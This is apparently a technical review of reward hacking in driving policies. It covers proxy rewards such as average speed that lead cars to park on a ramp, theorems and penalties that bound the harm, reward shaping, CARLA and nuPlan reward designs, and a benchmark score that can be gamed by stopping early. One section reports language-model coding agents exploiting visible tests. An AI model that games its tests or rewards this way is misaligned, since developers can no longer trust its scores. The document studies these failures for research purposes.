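| Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

Over all nine proxies, the true reward fell for five, and for four of those the fall was sudden.

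### Sudden changes with size

Pan and colleagues call these sudden falls in true reward phase transitions. The policy merges when the network is below a certain size and blocks the ramp when it is larger. The proxy reward jumps at about the size where the true reward drops.

There may be so little behaviour between merging and stopping because a car that creeps into fast traffic holds everyone up. A hesitant merge therefore gives a lower average speed than either a proper merge or no merge at all, and a policy that moves from merging to stopping gains little until it has changed over completely. This explanation is a guess, but it would apply to many driving choices, such as whether to overtake or enter a junction.

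Small-scale tests can miss sudden changes that appear in larger networks. A designer could train a series of small networks, see average speed and commute time improve together, and expect the same from a larger network that instead parks on the ramp. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch reward hacking.

The precision of the policy's actions and the length of training mattered as well as network size. When the traffic policy's accelerations were rounded to finer rather than coarser steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly the same but the true reward fell. In the video game, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one, although a larger network had done no harm there.

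Before a full training run starts, *SimHack* (2026) predicts when reward hacking will begin. It learns from how hacking developed in a set of reference runs, and its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates. The predictions are meant for comparing the risk of different training set-ups, not as exact forecasts. The method was developed for language models, so a designer of driving policies would first need reference runs in which a driving policy hacks its reward.

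### A high correlation can hide the harm

Reward hacking occurred even though most of the proxies were correlated with the true reward. To test whether the proxies were related to the goal in the first place, Pan and colleagues saved two versions of each policy, one from the first 1 per cent of training and one from the point where its proxy reward was highest. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs. In most tasks the correlation was strongly positive early on, and lower but still high after training.

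A metric can correlate strongly with the true reward across a policy's runs even when all of those runs are bad. Suppose a policy blocks the ramp on all 30 runs. When traffic is light, the cars on the motorway go faster and arrive sooner, so speed and commute time improve together from one run to the next. Every run would have been better if the car had merged, but the designer can't tell this from the correlation and has to compare the policy's true reward with that of another policy.

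Average speed at the merge was the exception, with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between average speed and short commutes in a version of the same task. They calculated the correlation moment by moment, on drives by a policy that imitates the Intelligent Driver Model, whereas Pan and colleagues used whole runs by policies in training. The two measurements differ in more than one way, so they do not contradict each other. But a designer who saw only the imitated human driving would have had good reason to choose average speed.

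### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

If the true reward is impractical to measure often, a designer might look for policies that behave strangely. Pan and colleagues set this up as a test. The detector gets a trusted policy, usually from a small network, that a person has checked and found acceptable, and must pick out the harmful policies from a collection of others.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and, every ten steps in the traffic tasks, ask how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. One detector averages these differences over the drive, and another takes their range. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random harmful policy as stranger than a random acceptable one, so tossing a coin would score 50 per cent. These are the results for one measure of difference, the Hellinger distance:

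| Task and flaw | Harmful / acceptable policies | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weight | 7 / 3 | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 9 / 7 | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, wrong concept | 7 / 16 | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 / 3 | 89% | 74% |

For the cars that stop on the ramp, the average difference was barely better than chance. The range did better there but poorly on the scope error. A designer who doesn't know which flaw the reward has can't know which detector to use. The samples are also small, with seven harmful and three acceptable policies making only 21 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the score by almost 5 points.

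Better detectors may well exist, but this approach would still measure how unusual a policy is, and a policy that drives much better than the trusted one is unusual too. Adding the detector to the reward is also risky, because training would then favour harmful behaviour that the detector misses. Pan and colleagues warn that a detector used in this way would have to keep working while the policy is optimised against it.

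### How far a policy can stray

Laidlaw and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2024, turned the designer's argument into a definition and a theorem. They start from a base policy, which represents the kind of driving the designer had in mind when choosing the metric. A metric is a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Training on the proxy is reward hacking if the new policy gets less true reward than the base policy.

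This definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that never arise under the base policy, which causes the problem at the ramp. It also sets a modest standard, because a policy that learns nothing useful is not hacking if it does no worse than the base policy.

Let P be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, and G the gain in true reward. Each is measured in standard deviations, according to how much that reward varies under the base policy. The theorem is

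G ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r.

D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. If the base policy spends a share p of its time taking a given action in a given situation, and the new policy spends a share q, this adds (q − p)² / p to D. Dividing by p gives more weight to behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If the base policy spends 1 per cent of its time stopped on the ramp and the new policy spends 21 per cent, D is about 4. At 51 per cent it is about 25. If the base policy never stops there, any stopping there by the new policy makes D infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

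Suppose r is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by 2 standard deviations. The square root of 1 − 0.8² is 0.6.

- If D is 4, the guaranteed gain in true reward is (2 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 1 standard deviation.
- If D is 25, the formula gives (2 − 0.6 × 5) / 0.8 = −1.25. The theorem guarantees no gain, and the true reward may have fallen.

The guarantee runs out at a D of about 11.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that moves with the true reward and a remainder that doesn't. With r = 0.8, the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.6 under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average remainder by spending more time where it is high, but the increase is at most 0.6 × √D. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. When D is 25, the remainder could account for 3 standard deviations of proxy gain, which is more than the whole gain.

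Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proved a tighter version, in which the guaranteed gain is rP − √((1 − r²) × (D − P²)). In the example, this raises the guarantee at a D of 4 from 1 to 1.6 standard deviations. But the guarantee still reaches zero at a D of about 11, so the policy can't stray any further than before and still be guaranteed a gain.

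### Penalising distance from human driving

The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to √D from the proxy reward during training, so that the policy improves the metric without leaving the situations in which the metric is known to work. Laidlaw and colleagues call this occupancy-regularised policy optimisation. A second neural network estimates the penalty by learning to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's.

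Developers of language models usually instead penalise differences between the actions the two policies would take in the same situation. In driving, small differences in action can add up. If the base policy holds a car at 20 m/s and the new policy's acceleration is 0.2 m/s² lower, the car stops after 100 seconds. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost any penalty based only on actions fails to give a guarantee like the one above.

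The comparison used the ramp task, with five training runs for each option. Below, a "situations" penalty compares only how much time the policies spend in each situation, while a "situations and actions" penalty also compares what they do there. KL divergence, the usual measure for language models, penalises very unusual behaviour less steeply than chi-squared does.

| Training | Median true reward (thousands) |
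|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 |
| Penalty on situations, chi-squared | −2.18 |
| Penalty on situations, KL | −1.34 |
| Penalty on actions, KL | −1.33 |
| Penalty on actions, chi-squared | −1.29 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, KL | −1.25 |
| Penalty on situations and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 |
| True reward instead of proxy | −0.93 |

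Without a penalty, the policy did 25 times worse than the imitated human drivers. The penalty that the theorem recommends achieved 84 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. But the penalties on actions, which have no theoretical guarantee, achieved 70 and 73 per cent, so most of the benefit on this task came from having any penalty at all.

These figures are for the best penalty weight tried. Finding it required the true reward, which a designer who relies on a proxy may not have. With half that weight, some runs of the recommended method still went badly wrong, and with a quarter of it the median fell to −54. With five times that weight, the result was −1.85, still better than the base policy, so a designer who has to guess the weight should err on the high side.

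### Later tests of the penalty

Liu and colleagues repeated the traffic experiment in 2026 and reproduced its main result. On their scale, the base policy scored −1,004 and the penalised policy −666. They also set the penalty weight from nine assumed values of r between 0.1 and 0.9. For the eight values up to 0.8, the largest weight was less than twice the smallest, but the true reward ranged from −673 to −1,109 and was worse than the base policy's in two cases.

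They also found a gap in the guarantee, because the penalised policy spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in situations the base policy never visited, which the theorem does not allow. Their alternative trains the policy against the worst reward function that still has a correlation of r with the proxy. The resulting policy scored −750 and avoided situations the base policy never visited. It scored −268 standard deviations under the worst reward function with that correlation, compared with about −19,600 for the original method. But this extra safety depends on assuming the right r. Of the values up to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a policy that beat the base policy on true reward.

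For three of the four policies compared, the worst case put more weight on headway than on speed or acceleration. These policies would look worst to someone who gave following distance much more weight than it had in the proxy.

Sometimes no weight on the penalty works. The penalty must be weak enough that a good new policy scores higher than the base policy, and strong enough that the good policy scores higher than a hacking policy. Suppose a careful merge adds 1 m/s to the average speed at a distance of 2 from the base policy, and blocking the ramp adds 2 m/s at a distance of 10. Any weight between 1/8 and 1/2 then ranks the careful merge first. If blocking the ramp had a distance of 3 instead, the weight would have to be both above 1 and below 1/2, which is impossible.

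In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked how often a workable weight exists in four small grid worlds. They compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and one trained on the true reward, using ten random seeds and several ways of measuring the distance. A workable weight existed in 42 of 160 cases. This share is weak evidence about driving, because the grid worlds are far simpler than traffic and in some of them the hack earns a very high reward. But the result shows that a workable weight, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues found at the ramp, can't be taken for granted.

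Their own method screens each new experience during training. It forecasts the policy with and without that experience, and discards the experience if including it would produce a policy that scores lower by the learner's current estimates. They point out that this fails if those estimates already rate the flawed behavior highly. If the estimates favor high average speed, for example, the method would probably accept a stopped car on the ramp.

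Another option is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) learns a correction from people's preferences between drives by the trained policy and drives by a reference policy. The paper argues that even a proxy that produces a very poor policy may need correcting in only a few situations.

### Were the proxies built to fail?

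Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to contain errors, so a critic can say that they found what they had put in. The criticism is fair as applied to the failure rate, since three failures among four such traffic proxies cannot be used to estimate how often a carefully chosen metric fails.

In the insulin task, the same policy could count as a failure in one paper and a success in another, depending on whether the goal is health or cost. Pan and colleagues used a medical measure of the patient's risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the goal, with a patient in mind who can't easily afford insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the goal and cost the proxy. Both groups found reward hacking.

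Metrics that designers chose in good faith have also failed. Traffic researchers were already using average speed before these experiments, and it backfired at Cui's merge. The reward functions that Knox and colleagues found flawed came from published driving research too. Jaeger and colleagues report that another reward used for CARLA sometimes taught cars to wait at green lights. Outside driving, Pan and colleagues cite YouTube, where optimising for watch time harmed users' satisfaction. The constructed proxies gave Pan and colleagues more control, because they could vary the size of the network while keeping everything else the same.

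### When more capability helps

In four of Pan and colleagues' nine cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward, and in one of those they raised it. That case was a video game in which the player flies a plane along a river. The proxy rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less, but they steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some of the policies, though, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could safely collect the proxy reward.

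Jaeger and colleagues saw something similar in CARLA. Increasing the number of samples per update left a policy trained with Roach's reward standing still, but it raised the Driving Score of a policy trained with their simpler reward for completing the route by 17 points. The Driving Score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. They chose a reward whose best possible policy also achieves the highest possible Driving Score.

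Recent studies of language models differ on whether more capable models exploit their tests more. *SpecBench* (2026) shows coding agents some of a program's tests and hides others. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests, but the stronger agents' scores dropped less. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating generally falls as models solve more problems, with no clear trend over time, but could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder problems. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its tests 8 per cent of the time, and models with 7 to 8 billion did so 45 to 50 per cent of the time.

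These results can all be right, because a very weak model can't find the loophole and a very strong one can often pass the tests by writing a correct program. The average-speed reward at the merge is different. Even for a more capable policy, actually merging never gives as high an average as leaving the car on the ramp, so capability alone can't be expected to solve the problem. With the route reward in CARLA, a car can earn the maximum by driving the route properly, and a better optimiser gets closer to doing so.

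Even then, a loophole may be easier to find than the intended solution. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models of several sizes, trained on images and text, with a weaker and a better reward. The lowest rate of hacking, which occurred when the largest model had the better reward and clean data, was still 11.9 per cent.

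## Rewards that prescribe how to drive

Average speed and outflow describe the traffic as a whole. Many reward functions also contain terms for how the learned car itself should drive, such as staying near the middle of its lane, keeping to a chosen speed or making few lane changes. Designers add these terms because they expect a car that drives this way to arrive safely, not because these behaviours are goals of the trip. They also add them because the terms, like gaps and speeds, have a value at every step.

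Rewarding a policy for how it drives is reward shaping. The policy trains on the sum of a true reward, which measures outcomes such as arrival, travel time and crashes, and a shaping reward for behaviour that the designer expects to improve those outcomes. Knox and colleagues point out that the standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and on reinforcement learning both advise designers to reward what they want achieved rather than the behaviour they think will achieve it. The reinforcement learning textbook adds that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the policy that training starts from.

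Rewards for outcomes can be hard to distinguish from rewards for style. One paper's reward function favored keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free, which is the law in some US states and a matter of style in others.

Style terms are still common, and they can be large. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains policies to drive fixed routes in CARLA. At every step, its reward subtracts 1 point for each metre per second by which the car's speed differs from 5 m/s. It also subtracts 10 times the square of the car's distance in metres from a reference path, with the distance capped at 1.5 metres. A car that moves 1.5 metres aside to pass a parked van loses 22.5 points per step. Over 22 steps it loses 495 points, almost as many as the 500-point penalty for a collision. A collision also ends the drive and forfeits the 200 points for arriving, so passing the van may still score higher, but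 the reward discourages the manoeuvre even when it is the right one.

### Thirteen papers out of nineteen

In their 2021 survey, Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 papers on learned driving clearly shaped the reward. Two more were arguable cases, and four did not shape it. Four of the 13 penalised distance from the centre of the lane. Others penalised changing lanes, not steering straight or having the turn signal on, and one rewarded overtaking.

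In one of these papers, a car learned to race in a video game. Its reward was v × (cos α − d), where v is the car's speed, α the angle between its heading and the road, and d its distance from the middle of the road. The researchers reported that the car did not take the best line, partly because it always tried to stay in the centre of the track. A racing driver enters a bend wide, cuts to the inside and leaves wide again. On a right-angled bend with a centre-line radius of 20 metres and 3 metres of usable road on either side, this line has a radius of about 37 metres, so a car with the same grip can take it about 37 per cent faster than the centre line. The researchers also tested a version that penalised distance from the middle only beyond half the road's width.

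Another paper subtracted 0.01 points for each lane change and gave 1 point for every two seconds of driving at the desired speed. Knox and colleagues object that the lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from a vehicle or pedestrian that is behaving unpredictably. Even such a small penalty could decide whether the car changes lanes, because the reward had no term for danger and so gave no points for moving away from a hazard.

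Style terms can also interact in ways that are easy to miss. A 2019 reward function gave 0.5 points for overtaking a vehicle and subtracted 0.25 for each lane change. A car that pulls out, passes one vehicle and pulls back in gains nothing from these two terms, but if it stays in the passing lane it earns 0.5 points for each additional vehicle it passes. Training would therefore favour staying in that lane, though this is a deduction from the formula.

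Outcomes can conflict too. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the penalties are weighted correctly, because saving fuel is part of the goal and the crash penalty would far outweigh the fuel penalty. Staying centred in the lane, however, is not a goal in itself, so a policy that gives up safety for it gains nothing of value.

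Eight of the ten papers examined in detail used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed which policy was best, and only two acknowledged using it. Readers of the other six can't tell which reward terms the designers cared about and which they added as hints.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight, including two that had not used reward shaping, had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the driving.

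This does catch obvious failures. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suggest that designers had probably noticed such loopholes and tuned them away. They worry that a reward tuned this way may suit only the conditions it was tuned under. Designers probably train for longer with the final reward than they did while testing candidates, and a comparison between algorithms will favour the one used for tuning. Experiments by Pan and colleagues on network size give some support to this worry, since a reward that worked for small networks failed suddenly for larger ones.

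Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. A designer may use it to tune a shaping reward kept separate from the true reward, because the shaping is only a training aid. A designer may also change the true reward after watching a policy drive, if the driving shows that the reward failed to measure something that matters.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can give hints without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how. The designer assigns every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for situations that look more promising. When the car moves from situation s to situation s′, the shaping reward is

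F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which rewards the car at each step for how good its situation is. Potential-based shaping rewards it for improving its situation, and takes the reward back if the situation gets worse.

The gap example from the start of the report shows the difference. The car ahead drives at 25 m/s and the gap starts at 30 metres. A direct bonus gives 1 point per second for every metre of gap. For the potential-based version, let the potential be the gap in metres, set it to zero when the drive ends, and ignore discounting. These are the totals after one minute:

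| What the learning car does | Direct bonus | Potential-based, before the end | Potential-based, after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps pace | 1,800 | 0 | −30 |
| Drops back at 20 m/s | 10,800 | 300 | −30 |
| Drops back for 30 seconds, then catches up | 6,300 | 0 | −30 |
| Stays parked | 46,800 | 1,500 | −30 |

With the direct bonus, a car can collect points for as long as the drive lasts, and the parked car collects the most. With the potential-based version, a car gains points when it opens the gap, gets nothing for holding it, and loses the points when it closes the gap. Any points left are subtracted at the end of the drive. The shaping rewards for every drive therefore add up to minus the potential of its starting situation, so they can't change which policy has the highest return. Without the final subtraction, the parked car would keep its 1,500 points.

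This still holds with discounting. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) multiplied by the discount factor γ, and the resulting −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. Each later step cancels a term from the step before it in the same way.

Slides from Brown University (2024) explain the rule through cycles. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop that returns to the same situation must add up to zero. Otherwise a car could go round the loop collecting points forever. Rewards for progress carry this risk. In a well-known case from 1998, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because riding towards the goal earned points and riding away from it lost none.

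Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind certain to preserve the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

The method could remove the conflict at the parked van. If the designer uses the penalty for distance from the path as a (negative) potential, the policy loses 22.5 points when it moves 1.5 metres aside and regains them when it moves back. The net penalty for passing the van is zero, however long it takes. But there is also no net penalty for driving along the edge of the lane for the whole journey. A designer who wants cars to keep to the middle, perhaps because other drivers expect it, has to include that in the true reward.

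Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the true reward. If crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked, it still does after shaping. According to a textbook chapter from the University of Queensland, the guarantee covers only the end result. Training may stop far from the best policy, and a misleading potential can slow it down. For example, with γ = 0.99, the gap potential subtracts 0.3 points at every step from a car that holds a safe gap of 30 metres, which could mislead a policy early in training.

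### Waiting at green lights

Early research on learned driving used simple rewards, such as a reward for forward speed, with the episode ending at any infraction. According to Jaeger and colleagues, this worked only on roads without other traffic. With other cars present, policies got too little feedback to learn from, so designers added terms to the reward. In their review of research with CARLA, Delavari and colleagues list sparse rewards among the persistent problems.

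The most influential reward design for CARLA came from Toromanoff and colleagues in 2020. A hand-written planner uses information from the simulator to compute the desired speed, position and heading at each moment. The speed term is 1 − |desired speed − actual speed| / 40, with speeds in km/h. Two other terms subtract up to 0.5 each, one for deviating from the desired position and one for deviating from the desired heading. Roach, a planner from 2021, has a similar reward.

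In experiments by Jaeger and colleagues, policies trained with the Roach reward sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at every step. If it stays still when the light turns green, it loses that reward until the next red light. Suppose the light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, at ten steps per second and 1 point per step. A car that never moves gets 300 of the 350 points in each cycle. Driving on could get all 350, but only if the policy can already steer and avoid other cars, so waiting is the better choice early in training.

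Many training runs eventually overcame this problem. But one fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up again after passing it, presumably because arriving later gave it a better chance of getting a red light.

A designer can block a loophole like this with another rule. Toromanoff's team ended the episode if the car stood still with no red light or obstacle ahead. A car moving at walking pace would presumably not trigger that rule.

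The hand-written planner also limits how good the policy can become, since the reward treats the planner's decisions as correct. Roach's planner picks the lane and the exact place for each lane change, and the training episode ends if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the chosen lane. If another car is in the way where the lane change is due, the learned car has to stop and wait, even on a motorway, but often it doesn't stop and the two cars collide.

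### One reward for completing the route

CaRL, the policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained in 2025, has a reward without a planner:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T.

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser infraction. T is the penalty of 1 point for a collision or for running a red light. Both of these also end the episode, as do leaving the road, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route and standing still for more than 90 seconds. In CARLA, the factors are:

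| Behaviour | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Driving off the lane centre, outside intersections | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Collision forecast within one second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Breaking any of six comfort limits | between 0.92 and 0.5 for the next 500 steps |

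On a 1-kilometre route, each metre is worth 0.1 points. If the car is 4 km/h over the limit and halfway between the lane centre and the marking, the speed and lane-position factors are both 0.5, and a metre earns 0.025 points. The car can't make up the difference later, because it can collect each metre of the route only once. A near miss loses more points, because a forecast collision halves the reward for the next 50 seconds. At the trained policy's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the car covers about 228 metres in that time and loses about 11 points.

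Waiting at a green light earns nothing under this reward. The total is capped at 100 points, so no behaviour can earn points indefinitely.

Jaeger and colleagues describe the principle as specifying what to do and leaving open how to do it. Their reward departs slightly from this because its lane-centre factor prescribes a driving style. They kept the factor because policies trained without it learned to drive but ignored lanes and looked unnatural.

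These factors differ from Roach's terms mainly in that they multiply the progress. Moving forward in a poor position earns less than doing so in a good one, but never less than standing still. If a reward instead adds separate terms for speed, position and heading, a car can receive some of them while stationary.

### Batch size

PPO computes each update from a mini-batch of recorded steps. Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with both rewards and two mini-batch sizes, and measured the Driving Score on 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

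| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The detailed guidance in the Roach reward helped when batches were small. With larger batches, the policy trained on that reward mostly stood still, while the policy trained on route completion improved. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that small batches make the updates noisier, and that this noise can move a policy away from poor behavior that smoother updates would leave in place.

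A simpler explanation may be that the policy with the Roach reward needed more training. If both batch sizes used the same total of about 10 million steps, the larger batches allowed only a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues don't report a run that would settle this.

With each reward at its better batch size, the scores are 38 and 34, a difference well within the variation between runs. Changing PPO's other settings had a bigger effect, raising the score with the Roach reward from 22 to 34.

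The case for the simple reward therefore depends on how well it scales. Training on 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384 raised the Driving Score from 31 to 64. The score started at 31 rather than 38 because the team had since widened the policy's view of the road, which made learning harder at first. The run took a week on eight GPUs. The best imitation-based planner scored 62, and a hand-written planner called PDM-Lite scored 73, although PDM-Lite is told in advance which dangerous situation is coming. The team did not test the Roach reward at this scale, so it is unclear whether it would have failed there.

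A simple reward may also suit some algorithms better than others. PPO learns from sums of rewards over many steps. Jaeger and colleagues expect that learning from their reward could be harder for algorithms that rely on step-by-step predictions, but they did not test any.

### A bonus for surviving in nuPlan

The same design worked in nuPlan, where CaRL trained on 500 million steps. The benchmark's overall score combines progress with time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, and drops to zero for serious failures such as an at-fault collision. The last row of the table shows a version of CaRL with a different reward and twice as much training.

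| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL, reward tuned to the score | 93.9 | 93.1 |

For this, Jaeger and colleagues had to loosen the reward's lane-centre factor to allow half a metre of deviation, since the middle of the lane is not always the best place on a street lined with parked cars. They also added the survival bonus mentioned earlier, because policies trained without it drove aggressively.

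The bonus is 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps, or 60 of the 100 points available. The route is worth the other 40. A car that stands still for the whole drive without being hit scores 60, and one that crashes halfway through both the route and the time scores just under 50. This reward therefore passes the crash-versus-parked test of Knox and colleagues, which the CARLA version fails, but it does so by rewarding the car for something other than completing its route.

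The tuned version departs further from the original design by adding separate terms for progress, time-to-collision, speed limits and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2 as in the benchmark's score. CaRL with this reward was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic, though some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

A reward with several added terms can therefore beat one based on route completion, at least when the terms match the metric. But a stationary car can collect the last three terms, which make up 11 of the 16 parts. This did little harm in nuPlan, because the car starts at the human driver's speed and can't avoid driving. When the team tried the reward in CARLA, where the car starts from rest, the driving got worse.

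### Tests of simple and shaped rewards since CaRL

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses CaRL's reward to train a policy that drives from camera images, whereas CaRL gets exact positions from the simulator. It starts with a model trained to imitate expert driving, which scored 18.4 on the same CARLA routes, and then uses reinforcement learning to correct the model's planned path and speed.

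| Training steps | Mini-batch | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 256 | 12.7 |
| 40 million | 1,024 | 25.3 |
| 100 million | 4,096 | 39.9 |

In Shi and colleagues' smallest run, reinforcement learning made the policy worse. This agrees with Jaeger and colleagues' finding that rewarding route completion works poorly at small scale but well at large scale. But Shi and colleagues increased the data and the batch size together and did not try a shaped reward, so their experiment does not show whether shaping would have failed.

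Their policy learned basic driving skills through imitation, without any style terms in the reward, much as the textbooks advise. *MILER* (2026), which adapts CaRL's training code to driving in unstructured terrain, instead starts with reduced penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving, so that the policy does not learn to stand still. It raises them to full strength over the first 2 per cent of training, which is close to the schedule that Knox and colleagues had proposed for crash penalties. Because the reductions are temporary, they don't change which policy is best under the final reward.

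A reward can also be too simple. *DriveMind* (2025) compared its method with several earlier rewards, including one that penalised only collisions. Policies trained on that reward with PPO ended up at almost zero speed. Route completion works as a single reward because a car has to drive to earn it.

In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) call the CaRL reward from Jaeger's team "heavily engineered" and take nearly the opposite approach, rewarding the car for staying close to a recorded human drive. One term decreases as the car gets farther from where the human was at that moment, and the other decreases as the difference in speed grows. The formula is short, but it prescribes the driving more completely than Roach's reward does, because it specifies the car's position at every step.

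Their policy scored 90.4 in nuPlan's replayed traffic and 86.5 in reactive traffic. The reactive score was the highest among the imitation-based planners they compared, but below CaRL's 90.6. Its training reward levelled off after about 80 million steps, compared with CaRL's 500 million, which fits the view that detailed hints reduce the training needed. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison.

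Canevaro and colleagues divide the distance by how far the human travelled during the step, so that the same error counts for less at high speed. When they used the raw distance instead, the reactive score fell sharply, to 47.6. The method also requires other cars to replay their recorded movements during training, because if they reacted to the learned car, the human's path would no longer be the right one to follow.

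Two other studies added terms to a reward that already measured driving quality through a benchmark score based on recorded scenes. In *CAR-VLA* (2026), reinforcement learning with that reward alone raised the progress part of the score from 86.3 to 93.5 but worsened collisions, road-keeping and time-to-collision, and the total score fell 1.3 points to 87.2. Adding a reward for the geometry of the planned path raised the total to 89.7 and recovered most of the lost safety.

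*CARE-Drive* (2026) found almost no benefit from adding a progress term to the reward. All versions started from the same partly trained policy and were trained equally long. The best weight for the term raised the score from 88.7 to 88.8, and doubling that weight lowered it to slightly below 88.7.

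## Scores used to judge a finished driving policy

*CAR-VLA* and *CARE-Drive* trained policies on a benchmark score that researchers had devised to compare finished policies. Such a score is also a proxy, so a higher score is weaker evidence of better driving once teams tune their software to raise it or train on it directly.

### The Driving Score in CARLA

The best-known example is the Driving Score of the CARLA Leaderboard, the public test for the CARLA simulator. It multiplies the percentage of each route that the car completed by an infraction penalty, then averages the results over all routes. In *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty starts at 1 and each infraction multiplies it by a factor. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route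 but hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35.

The trouble starts on long routes. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, approximated the expected score as

100 × x × I^(Lx),

where L is the length of the route in kilometres, x is the share of it that the car completes, and I is the factor by which infractions shrink the penalty in a typical kilometre. Route completion grows steadily with distance, but the penalty shrinks exponentially.

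After d kilometres, driving further raises route completion at a relative rate of 1/d per kilometre and lowers the penalty multiplier at a relative rate of −ln I per kilometre. The two effects cancel at d = −1/ln I, and driving beyond that point reduces the score. This best stopping distance is the same for any route longer than it.

Suppose a car commits 1.4 infractions per kilometre and each multiplies its score by 0.65. On a 10 km route it commits 14, so finishing the route scores 100 × 0.65^14, or 0.24. Stopping after 1.66 km scores 6.1, about 25 times as much. If the infractions come at random instead of evenly, a few drives with unusually few infractions raise the averages. Finishing then scores about 0.7 on average, and stopping near 2 km gives the highest average, about 7.5.

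### A policy that scored five times as much by stopping

Zimmerlin and colleagues tried this with TransFuser++, a policy that learned to drive by imitating a hand-written planner. They estimated I at 0.43, which puts the best stopping distance at 1.18 km, and programmed the car to stop for good after 1.5 km. These are the results for the same model on 20 validation routes, which average 12.4 km and contain about 100 hazardous situations each:

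| | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The version that keeps going drives no worse than the one that stops. The engineers used a line of algebra to find the loophole themselves, without any reinforcement learning.

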